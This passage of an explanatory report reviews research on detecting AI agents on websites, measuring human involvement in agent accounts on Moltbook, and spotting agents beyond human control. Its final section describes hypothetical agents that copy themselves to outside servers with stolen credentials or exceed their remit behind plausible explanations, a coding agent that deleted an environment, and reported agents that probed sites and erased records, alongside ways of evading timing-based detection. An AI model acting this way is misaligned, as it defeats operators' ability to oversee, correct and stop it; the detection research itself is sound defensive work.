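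With mouse, scroll and key events alone, FP-Agent's F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.63 when it was tested on flight booking, a task it hadn't been trained on. Adding browser traits kept the score above 0.93 on every new task. But the agents ran on the same few computers in training and testing, so those traits may have helped FP-Agent recognise the computers.

The human baseline has a similar weakness, because the students used their own computers and no agent ran on those machines. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that people and agents never have the same browser fingerprint.

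### Naming the agent system

Attribution goes further than detection by naming the system behind a session. A site could use it to apply different rules to different companies' agents, even if the agents don't sign their requests. *Whose Agent Are You?*, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each. The pages contained small difficulties, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, or quiz answers whose labels in the page's code didn't match the visible text.

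Mouse and keyboard behaviour identified every agent correctly, including the three with nearly identical connections. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. The other four skipped the task on the last page in all 30 runs, perhaps because they planned all their steps in advance and then left out the last one.

The classifier's evidence included which pages a visitor had reached, so it could separate those two groups without mouse data. Ordinary websites have no set seven-page route, so much of that evidence would be missing. With 30 runs per agent, a perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

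A site that wants to act during the visit also needs to detect agents quickly. After three requests, the combined evidence gave an F1 score just above 0.6. The connection and headers contributed most at that stage, and behaviour became useful only as it accumulated. FP-Agent needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with all its evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone.

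An attribution can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues recorded ChatGPT Agent pasting its text and Skyvern, an open-source agent, typing short entries key by key. Months later, the Amherst researchers recorded their ChatGPT agent typing every character and Skyvern pressing no keys. The two teams may have recorded different versions, or different products with the same name. Either way, a classifier trained on the typing habits in the earlier sessions could not have used them to identify the agents in the later ones.

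| Study | Agents | People | Scripts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* | One model on one tool, 1,025 sessions | Public recordings of CAPTCHA solving | Simulated | No agent missed | People and agents recorded by different methods |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six, about 1,080 visits | The researchers, 40 visits | Real, default settings | 99.3% accuracy | Very few human visits |
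| Wang and colleagues | Seven, 1,000 sessions each | 56 students | None | F1 of 1.00, but lower on new tasks | No scripts to confuse with agents |
| *Whose Agent Are You?* | Six, 30 runs each | 30 people on one laptop | Three crawlers that ran no page code | 100% accuracy | One fixed route through seven pages |

No row combines varied people on their own computers, several agents, and working browser scripts that try to stay hidden. A shop or travel site gets all three kinds of visitor, so the scores are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

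### An agent in its user's own browser

Claude for Chrome runs in the user's existing browser. It connects from the user's home IP address with that browser's TLS handshake, and it can use the cookies that keep the user logged in. Its visits to a travel site therefore look like those of a returning customer on a familiar computer.

The network layers are of little use for recognising AI agents. When Fayolle and colleagues classified visits by address or handshake alone, they repeatedly confused tools that ran on the same laptops. Browser traits separated Claude for Chrome from the researchers' own visits, but the researchers used Chrome for only 20 of their visits, so each test had about four.

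Behaviour is more promising evidence. Claude for Chrome normally fills a text box without pressing any keys, and its pointer jumps from one target to the next. But people who use a password manager, a screen reader or only a keyboard can leave similar traces, and are probably the most likely to be mistaken for AI agents. None of the four studies set out to test these users.

A shared browser also makes it easy for the person and the agent to take turns. Suppose a customer spends 50 seconds choosing a flight, producing 15 pointer events per second, and then lets the agent finish in 10 seconds with two clicks. The whole session averages 12.5 events per second (752 in 60 seconds), which looks human. A detector that examined each ten-second stretch could notice the change, but it would have only the agent's two clicks to judge.

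### The privacy cost

To find agents by their mouse and keyboard activity, a site would have to record every visitor, since it doesn't yet know which ones are agents. Packer's count implies that it would record about 280 people for every agent.

Such records can identify individuals. *Whose Agent Are You?* cites research by Crichton, Cranor and Christin, who analysed the browsing behaviour of more than 150,000 people over two years. They found that a person loses 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new session. Adding browser traits made identification more accurate. FP-Agent also needed about a minute to reach its best performance, so a site that collects enough data to recognise an agent may well be able to recognise a returning customer who hasn't logged in.

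A site can reduce the risk by keeping less data. If something like the Munich pair works in practice, the page's code could compute the mouse event rate and the click-duration spread in the visitor's browser and send only those two numbers. They would reveal far less about a person than a full record of pointer movements. But a simpler detector is probably easier to fool, and the site would have no detailed record to check when a customer complained of being wrongly blocked.

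The researchers faced the same conflict. Wang and colleagues scrambled the students' network addresses and disabled some of the scripts that collect identifying data on the students' version of the site. The Amherst team had all 30 participants use a researcher's laptop so that the server would not log their own devices. These precautions protected the participants but made the human data less like a real site's traffic. When the Amherst classifier used the handshake to identify human visitors, it may have been detecting only that laptop.

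## Measuring human involvement in an account

A person's part in running an account can change from week to week. Someone might write an agent's instructions in January, correct the agent twice in February, and type a post in its name in March. Even a detector that recognised the agent's software on every visit to a website would not show how much of the account's behaviour came from that person.

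### Ways to take part

A person can be involved in at least five ways, and they leave different traces in the times at which the account posts.

| What the person does | Example | Trace in the posting times |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the configuration | Tells the agent in a file to be brief and to argue | None once the agent is running |
| Sets a goal | Asks the agent to promote a new product this month | Usually none |
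| Prompts single actions | Tells the agent to comment on a news story now | A post outside the usual rhythm |
| Approves actions | Reads each draft and presses "Send" | Delays that depend on when the person looks |
| Posts directly | Writes a post and sends it from the agent's account | The person's own hours, or any hours if a scheduler sends it |

These rows aren't ordered by how much control a person has. A person who writes a detailed configuration and never looks at the account again may shape its posts more than one who approves every draft without reading it. Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy rank what a user does while an agent runs and leave out the configuration. An account can also fit several rows. For example, a mixed account, run by both a person and software, might post on a timer all week and then publish a post written by its operator on Saturday.

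### Humans, bots and "cyborgs"

Researchers studying Twitter faced a simpler version of this problem before language models could run accounts. Chu and colleagues used an account's tweeting behaviour, content and profile to class it as a human, a bot or a "cyborg", their word for a mixed account. Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft report in *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users* that this sample contained about five humans and four cyborgs for every bot, so a person took part in about four out of five accounts that used automation.

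Gilani and colleagues went back to two classes, counting an account as automated if it tweeted through a scheduling tool or a program. Four trained computer scientists labelled 3,536 accounts, and any two of them agreed 89% of the time on average. But BotOrNot, a detector that estimates how likely an account is to be a bot, matched their labels only 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

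Different definitions may explain part of this poor result. BotOrNot was trained on a list of known social bots, whereas the automated accounts in this study included those of world-famous organisations. If a newspaper's editors write every tweet and leave only the timing to a scheduler, the account is automated by Gilani and colleagues' definition, but it is better described as human-operated.

In *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*, Overdorf and Schwartz (2020) propose asking who or what created an account (the "originator"), who or what controls it during a given period (the "controller"), and to what extent each is a program or a person. They consider the choice between program and person a false dichotomy. They imagine someone who creates a spare account to back up their own side of an argument and gradually comes to use it as their main one. A hacker later takes over the account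 for a network of bots, then rents the network to one customer after another.

Specifying a period is useful because a single label for this account's whole history would be wrong most of the time. Overdorf and Schwartz offer a way of thinking about categories rather than a finished set, and they don't set a threshold for how automated an account must be to count as a cyborg. The person who writes an agent's configuration also doesn't clearly fit as either their originator or their controller, since a program both creates the posts and controls the account from day to day.

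### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum laid out like Reddit but intended only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Most ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, which has a "heartbeat" feature that prompted them at intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post or comment. Accounts discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

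Researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database. They found roughly 17,000 human accounts behind the claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. The study *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) acknowledges that some people may have imitated agents and that one person may have controlled several.

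A manifesto on Moltbook could have come from an agent acting on its own, an agent someone had just prompted, a script using an agent's password, or a person typing. Li tried to separate agents acting alone from those under human influence by looking at when each account posted.

### Li's measure

Moltbook's instructions told agents to leave at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular times. The coefficient of variation measures this irregularity. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, *s*, divided by their mean, *m*:

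CV = *s* / *m*

Because the result is a ratio, it allows a comparison between an account that posts hourly and one that posts weekly. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over 14 days, then processed them in four steps:

1. Use only posts. Agents can answer a mention immediately, without waiting for the heartbeat, so comments would hide the rhythm.
2. Keep accounts with at least five posts, which gives at least four gaps.
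3. Remove gaps shorter than one second, on the assumption that these are duplicate submissions.
4. Compute the coefficient for each account and sort the accounts by fixed cut-offs.

A coefficient below 0.5 counts as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had posted often enough to classify.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's category | Accounts | Share | Interpretation |
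|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | Undecided |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

("Mixed" here refers to the timing, not to a mixed account.) By this measure, 15.3% of the classifiable accounts were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. These groups made up only 2.7% and 9.6% of all 55,932 accounts, because 82% had posted too little to classify.

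### The measure on three accounts

Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours. A person posts every morning, sometimes a little early or late. A script sends 100 posts one second apart, waits 24 hours and sends one more. The script's record has 99 gaps of one second and one of 86,400 seconds.

| Account | Mean gap | Standard deviation | CV | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a four-hour heartbeat | 4 hours | 0 | 0 | Autonomous |
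| Person who posts every morning | 24 hours | 45 minutes | 0.03 | Autonomous |
| Script that posts in a burst | 865 seconds | 8,597 seconds | 9.9 | Human-influenced |

Only the agent gets the right label. The person is too regular, and the script is far too irregular because one long wait makes up nearly all of its total time.

Li classified a real flood of posts the same way as the script. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a report on harmful content on the site, describes two accounts that probably had a single operator. On 31 January they published a slogan beginning "Karma for Karma" 199 times in one minute and, 17 minutes later, 4,999 times in another, which is faster than anyone can type. Li found a group of 118 posts with this slogan and classed all of them as very irregular, and therefore human-influenced.

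"Human-influenced" is right in the sense that somebody must have launched the program, but in that sense the label would cover every script and wouldn't show who decided on each post. The third step also throws away much of the evidence. If the 4,999 posts were evenly spread over their minute, they were about 12 milliseconds apart, and Li's method would discard those gaps as duplicates.

Purely random timing gives a coefficient of variation of 1, which is also Li's cut-off for human influence. If an account is equally likely to post at any moment, however long ago it last posted, the gaps between its posts follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The median account on Moltbook scored 1.08, which is close to the value for random timing and so hardly distinctive of humans.

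The coefficient is also quite unreliable when an account has few posts. An account that posts five times at random moments has a 13% chance of scoring below 0.5, or 20% with the other common formula for the standard deviation. The chance falls as the number of posts grows, but some of the 15.3% may be accounts with no rhythm. An account with only five posts also can't score above 2 by either formula, so it can never count as "very irregular".

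### Obedient agents with irregular timing

An agent with a perfectly regular heartbeat may still not be classified as autonomous, because, as Li describes, it decides at each waking whether it has anything to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its wakings scores 0.71 and is classified as undecided. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wakings to be classified as autonomous.

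Outages on Moltbook can raise an account's coefficient of variation. The site went offline for about 44 hours during the study, and Li describes removing very short gaps but not this long one. If it stayed in the data, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for the full 14 days would have 73 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap. The mean gap would be 4.54 hours and the standard deviation 4.62, giving a coefficient of 1.02, which would classify the agent as human-influenced. An agent with the outage and only 20 four-hour gaps would have a coefficient of 1.44.

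The heartbeat interval also changed in the middle of Li's two weeks. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the interval went from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for eight days under the old interval and five days under the new one would score about 1.2, even without the outage.

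Li reports that autonomous accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day. Posting every four hours would produce only six posts, which suggests that many regular accounts weren't following the four-hour heartbeat. Some may have adopted the half-hourly heartbeat. Others may have run on a timer their operator chose, which an ordinary script can use as easily as an agent can.

### How Li tested the labels

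Li had no accounts whose human involvement was already known, so Li could only test the labels indirectly. One test compared timing with content, such as advertising, phrases like "task completed", and forced talk about being an AI. Another compared timing with features of the operator's Twitter account, such as whether it had any followers. Li expected both the content and the account features to be related to human influence.

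Neither content nor ownership was related to timing. The strength of association was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and differences that small could easily arise by chance. Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human involvement. That may be true, since an operator can have an agent post advertisements on a perfectly regular schedule. But the result would be the same if timing had little to do with human involvement.

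Li therefore relies mainly on the outage. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents. The paper gives two accounts of what happened next:

- **People first.** The abstract and discussion report that human-influenced accounts returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.
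- **Agents first.** A passage on changes over time reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February because agents "that required no manual reconfiguration" resumed before their operators did.

Both percentages could be correct because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other on whether the agents needed someone to reconnect them. The 36.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main result, that 54.8% of accounts were irregular.

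The outage could have produced both patterns by itself. An account that posted before the shutdown and again within six hours of the restart has a gap of nearly two days in its record, which raises its coefficient no matter who or what runs it. A three-day window that begins after the restart excludes that gap, so more accounts will look regular. Testing the idea properly would require classifying accounts by their timing before the outage and then recording the order in which they returned.

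Even the shutdown's start date is uncertain, because Li gives 31 January in some places and 1 February in others. Only the later date fits the figure of 44 hours, and posts that 10a Labs recorded on the evening of 31 January also support it. Li acknowledges writing the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that it may still contain errors.

### Who started the religion?

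The paper's best-known conclusion is that people, not agents, were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous. Li looked for the first account to mention each of six themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and found that none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

However, timing could classify only four of the six, three as irregular and one as undecided. If 15.3% of classifiable accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), so finding none would not be surprising even if the themes had nothing to do with who ran the accounts.

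A fall in one type of post after the restart isn't a reliable sign that humans had prompted those posts. Li also points out that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% after the restart, which could mean that they had depended on operators who didn't come back. But posts about "my human" fell too, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes those to a suggestion in Moltbook's instructions.

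Li recounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. The conclusion about the famous posts may well be right, but these checks of individual posts support it better than the coefficient does.

### The busiest accounts

In April 2026, Zerhoudi and colleagues at the University of Passau applied the same statistic to a larger collection from Moltbook and interpreted it in nearly the opposite way. They took the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of a 40-day period and called an account irregular if its coefficient was 0.7 or more. Ninety-nine of the 100 were irregular.

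These accounts were clearly automated. Most typically acted again within four minutes, and many within one. The busiest carried out 58,995 actions with a median gap of 12 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can type. Language models usually need seconds to write a reply, so either a program had prepared the text in advance or many copies of a model were writing at once.

The two studies measured slightly different things. The Passau researchers counted comments as well as posts, while Li left comments out because they are irregular. Li also set a higher cut-off for human influence and removed gaps under a second, which make up 26% of the Passau data. Li's method might therefore not have labelled these 99 accounts human-influenced. The 100 busiest accounts are also unlikely to be typical, since accounts get onto that list by commenting heavily. But they show that irregular timing alone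 is not evidence of a person.

The Passau team also tested whether the timing was random. They pooled 545,833 gaps from all 100 accounts and compared them with an exponential distribution. The fit was poor, with far more very short gaps than expected, and they concluded that the accounts worked in bursts. Pooling weakens this test, because a mixture of fast and slow accounts won't fit a single exponential curve even if each account posts at random. The 142,573 gaps of less than a second are stronger evidence of automation, because counting them doesn't require fitting a curve.

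### How operators' files shape agents

None of these timing measures can detect a person who does all the work beforehand. An OpenClaw agent reads several files that its operator can write: SOUL.md describes its personality, HEARTBEAT.md lists what to do each time it wakes, and MEMORY.md carries notes from one session to the next. 10a Labs calls the result "delegated agency", in which software carries out human instructions while also responding to other agents and to the site. It adds that some operators probably direct their agents precisely and others leave them a lot of freedom.

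A Columbia University experiment measured how much an agent's SOUL.md file can affect what it writes. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, which Meta had already bought. Five of the agents differed only in SOUL.md. The one told to speak rarely but with certainty averaged 9 words per post or comment, compared with 92 for the one with the default file and 261 for one set up to explain things. An agent told to be contrary used a phrase of disagreement about once in every three sentences, three times the default agent's rate.

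A timer activated all the agents, so nobody had to operate an account during the week to produce these differences. Only one agent used each version of the file, which makes small differences hard to trust, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 9 and 261 words. Changing the language model had a smaller effect, with the average length ranging from 92 to 216 words.

An operator can also shape an agent without meaning to. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 agents with their operators' Twitter accounts and compared them on 43 features, including topics, emotions and sentence length. Agents resembled their own operators more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the operator had not written a public description for the agent. Luo and colleagues think the resemblance develops partly through everyday use, as an agent handles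 its operator's messages and documents. Consistent with this, 34.6% of the agents revealed personal information about their operators in public posts.

The missing description is only weak evidence that the operator gave no instructions, because SOUL.md isn't public and may have been detailed. Some of the resemblance could also come from operators who wrote the posts themselves. The study shows that accounts resemble their operators in some ways, but it can't separate the effects of the operator's instructions, habits and own writing.

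Both an agent's operator and Moltbook's staff can write its instructions. Agents download one of their checklists from the site's server, so the staff can change what thousands of them do by editing a single file. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that daily posts fell by 48% after a new version, around 1 March, included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. There was no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed. Still, a researcher who studied only the timing of posts could easily mistake the effect of such an edit for thousands of operators losing interest.

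### Agents that hire people

Researchers have more evidence when a site records how each post was submitted. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do things that software can't, such as photographing a place or making a delivery. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 job advertisements publicly visible on 20 February.

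The server gives each advertiser an identifier whose prefix depends on how they logged in. Of the 303 advertisements, 204 came from website logins, 52 from programs with an access key, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. Software therefore sent at least 99 advertisements, or 32.7%. The number could be higher, because a program that controls a browser would count as a website user. A separate field was supposed to give the type of advertiser, but it read "human" for 300 of the advertisements, including all 99 from software.

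Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three further signs of automation:

- **Bursts.** Among the advertisements from software, 42% of consecutive pairs arrived less than a minute apart, compared with 17% of those from the website. The busiest account using the Model Context Protocol posted 20 times with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".
- **Reused wording.** Many titles were nearly identical. Comparing every pair of titles produced 55 groups of near-duplicates across the site.
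- **Return addresses.** Some advertisements gave a web address to which workers should send their results, so that a program could collect them. In one series, workers had to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer.

One return address in that series was 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker who used it would have sent the answer to their own machine. An operator who had read the advertisement carefully would probably have noticed the mistake, which is some evidence that nobody checked the advertisement before it went out.

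Together, these signs are more informative than the timing of posts alone, but they show automation rather than autonomy. A fixed script could fill in a template, post it every 28 seconds and collect the answers without any language model. Mehta and Deshkumar note that a person can use an access key directly and can supervise an agent that uses the protocol. The 32.7% is therefore a minimum for advertisements that software sent, and the figure for those that an agent chose to post could be much smaller.

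People can also be hired to perform online tasks. One advertisement offered up to 500 people a dollar each to follow a social-media account. Anyone who accepted would use their own account from home, with natural mouse movements and irregular timing. Every test of the visitor would correctly detect a human, even if software had chosen which account to follow.

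## Searching for agents that no one controls

An agent's operator is someone who could redirect or stop it, even if they never do, so an account can run for months without anyone touching it and still have an operator. A man who set up an agent in March and forgot about it is still its operator as long as he could switch it off. If he switches it off but a copy keeps running on a server he doesn't know about, the copy has no operator.

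The forgotten agent and the copy may look the same from outside because both use a language model and work without a person. A detector that sorts visitors into scripts, people and agents would give them the same label. They differ in whether somebody can stop them, which nobody can observe until somebody tries. Useful evidence therefore concerns who rents the agent's servers, who pays for its model, and who answers messages about it. Failing to find an operator is only weak evidence that none exists, because spammers and thieves try to stay hidden.

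### Leaving the environment or exceeding the remit

In *Signals in the Noise*, published on 23 June 2026, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues asked whether outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. Working through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, they interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security, AI safety and investigation using public sources. The study treats loss of control as a matter of degree and builds on two hypothetical cases.

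In one, an agent inside an AI company's research systems obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside servers. By the time the researchers isolate the original, several copies are running elsewhere.

In the other case, the agent stays where its owner put it but does more than it was authorised to do. For example, a defence ministry's supply system might start redirecting stock based on its own assessment of threats, and give explanations that satisfy anyone who asks. A much milder version has already happened. According to the study, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was meant to make a routine change but decided to delete and rebuild the whole environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

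An escaped agent needs servers, money and network connections, and each of these can leave a trace outside the organisation it came from. An agent that exceeds its remit has a known owner and permission for every login. Catching it means comparing what it did with what its owner wanted, which usually takes internal records. Bollinger and colleagues consider agents that exceed their remit the more urgent problem, because AI systems already have the abilities this requires. Such an agent can also become an escaped agent if it begins to acquire resources outside the organisation.

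Some of their interviewees worried that people would check an agent's work less and less as it proved useful. The operator could then still stop the agent but would no longer know when to.

### Twelve traces

The study rates twelve traces by how feasible it is to detect them from public sources and how much they would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Published transcripts of AI systems disobeying or manipulating users | High | High |
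| Effort or skill out of proportion to the task | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run the models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the agent is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other servers | Low (high with regulators' access) | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
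| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Software suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up servers and choose names | Medium | Medium |
| Strange chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

These are working judgements based on interviews and earlier literature. Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case of an uncontrolled agent to test them on, so nobody knows how often each trace would appear when such an agent is present or when it is absent. The study also gives two different lists of the top three traces. Both include transcripts, but one adds outside connections and misleading explanations, while the other adds disproportionate effort and traffic to model companies.

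The evidence for using transcripts comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which collected more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as a system deceiving its user or getting round a safeguard. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. The great advantage of these transcripts is that they record real interactions rather than laboratory tests. But people tend to share the conversations that surprised them, and the rise could partly reflect more people using agents or posting about them.

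A transcript also exists only because a user saved it. Transcripts can therefore reveal agents that go beyond what they were authorized to do, but an agent with no operator has nobody to publish its conversations. The closest substitute is a complaint from someone who dealt with the agent, and that person may well mistake it for a spammer.

Disproportionate effort has a similar gap as a sign of an uncontrolled agent. One interviewee imagined an attacker disguising some code. A person would scramble one function and rename a few variables, while an agent might scramble the entire codebase because it doesn't get tired or bored. Another example is a very sophisticated attack on a trivial target. This part of the study rests on three interviewees, none of whom had a documented attack by an uncontrolled agent to go by. Even if they are right about agents, thoroughness is evidence of an AI agent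 but not much evidence that no one controls it, because an agent would be just as thorough if a person told it to disguise the code.

Unexpected connections are more relevant to finding agents that no one controls. If an agent copies itself to a new server and sets up a website there, public logs of encryption certificates and domain names may record the site. An investigator could then look for other sites with the same hosting pattern. But an agent that only sends outgoing requests needs neither a certificate nor a domain name. Server companies hold the records that would reveal it, so the study rates this trace low for anyone without regulators' access.

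### The companies that run the models

An agent can rent servers in many places, but if it depends on one of the most capable models, it must send each step of its reasoning to one of the few companies that can run such models. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that such a model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, the specialised processors used for AI, and some designs need 72 or more. An escaped agent can't easily take that hardware with it. The director therefore called monitoring traffic to these companies "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

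The server company and the model company each have part of the evidence. The server company can tell that a rented machine keeps contacting a model company, although encryption hides what they exchange. The model company receives the requests themselves and knows which customer account pays for them.

The server company's traffic records are weak evidence on their own, because so many ordinary programs now contact model companies. According to the study, only unusual scale or timing would stand out, and it rates timing lowest of all the traces. Spending may not stand out either. The study estimates that a very active agent would write about 5 million tokens a day at a cost of around $75, which many small software firms could spend without anyone noticing. The study counts this traffic among the signs that people can monitor without privileged access, but an outside researcher would usually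 need records from one of the companies.

The customer account is more informative because it may lead to a person who can explain the agent, or to the victim of a stolen access key. The model company can also cancel the key, so an agent that relies on one company's model is not wholly beyond control if the company recognises the agent and it has no other key.

An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own machine sends no requests to a model company and creates no bill. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that it leaves almost no external traces. Their interviewees weren't very worried, because models on consumer computers costing under $5,000 had "extremely limited" reasoning. That judgement dates from the first half of 2026 and may not last. It also doesn't cover an agent that runs a larger downloaded model on rented GPUs. No model company is involved in that case, but the server company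 still has a customer renting expensive hardware.

Safety training may not restrain such an agent either. The study cites an analysis of 8,608 collections of downloadable models that people had modified to weaken their safeguards. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

### Why the experts distrusted timing

The three experts who assessed behavioural signs for the study all doubted that working quickly through the night is a clear sign of an agent, even though agents don't sleep. One described an old arms race in which attackers learned that perfectly even timing exposed their programs and began adding random delays. Defenders then tried to recognise the method behind the delays. Another expert expected an uncontrolled agent to keep office hours as a disguise. The third thought it might not need a disguise, since an agent in no hurry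 could divide a large task into ordinary steps with ordinary timing.

Other practitioners in the same study had a higher opinion of timing and thought it was the technique investigators could apply most readily. Their best example was an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. Hardly anyone could keep submitting code for that long, though the study goes too far in calling it physiologically impossible, since people have stayed awake for longer. The same activity could also come from a script or from several people sharing the account.

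Timing is good at ruling out a lone person at a keyboard. Palisade used it that way in its honeypot, and one person could not have typed 4,999 Moltbook posts in a minute. But timing cannot rule out an operator, because a closely supervised agent can run all night just as an uncontrolled one can. This justifies the low rating better than the ease of imitation does, because it applies even to agents that hide nothing.

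Timing is more informative when it links an account to another event. Bollinger and colleagues suggest comparing changes in behaviour with the dates of model updates and other releases. If forty accounts on different websites went silent in the same minute, they would probably share a server or an off switch, and someone usually controls such a switch.

### The first test cases

The experts also disagreed about how to search for something nobody has encountered. One of the three recommended anomaly detection, which means defining normal behaviour and flagging everything else. But a security engineer who had worked on detection for years said of such attempts, "we never really succeeded at that". Patterns compiled from known attacks had worked better. Both could be right, because compiling a pattern requires a first example, and in June there was no example of an agent that no one controls.

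A loose example already existed, though almost nobody knew about it. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that agents describing themselves as OpenAI's had made about 18,000 posts on a German programming wiki, where they had been sharing answers to web-research tasks. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

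*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents began posting on public wikis on 24 May. On 2 June, a moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. From 16 June, the agents made roughly 13,000 edits in a week, or about one every 47 seconds. Their activity dropped to zero on 22 June, the day before the Arcadia study appeared, and they made a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July.

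The activity was so clearly abnormal that the moderator noticed it without an anomaly detector, but couldn't tell from that what it was. The researchers discovered what it was two months after the last edits, when they went looking for agents because other agents from OpenAI had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how, once the first example was public, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours he was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. His volunteer group has since traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this hasn't been independently confirmed. His method matches the study's trace about agents' habits, which the study rated only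 medium on both scales.

Others searched the public records of websites that the agents had used. *OpenAI’s rogue agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed tens of thousands of visits to a single news address. The agents had written their data queries into those visits, where anyone could read them. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found about 30,000 scans on a web security service that agents may have made. They graded the evidence by confidence and could link only some of the activity to groups of agents already attributed to OpenAI. The activity dated back to at least 6 March, more than six months before they published.

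Disproportionate effort worked fairly well as a sign. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes aggressive probing and two crude, failed hacking attempts, apparently all for data that was already public.

Outsiders got no help from the model company. The wiki agents appear to have been running inside OpenAI, so the company best placed to monitor their requests was also their operator. OpenAI has confirmed its role, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports the researchers' claim that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the wiki after the posting began. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, which would explain why they suddenly went silent,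 but so would the end of a batch of tasks.

The wiki case therefore falls between the study's two imagined cases. The agents acted on outside websites in ways their developer hadn't intended, but they had an operator that could probably stop them. The case shows that outsiders can find misbehaving agents, although they did so months late, but not whether they can recognise an agent with no operator. Axios adds that most of the newly found sites have no known company behind them, but an unidentified operator may still exist.

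These searches also find only agents whose traces survive. In the wiki case, the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security found signs of agents erasing records. An agent that succeeded would be missing from every count.

### An account that never rests

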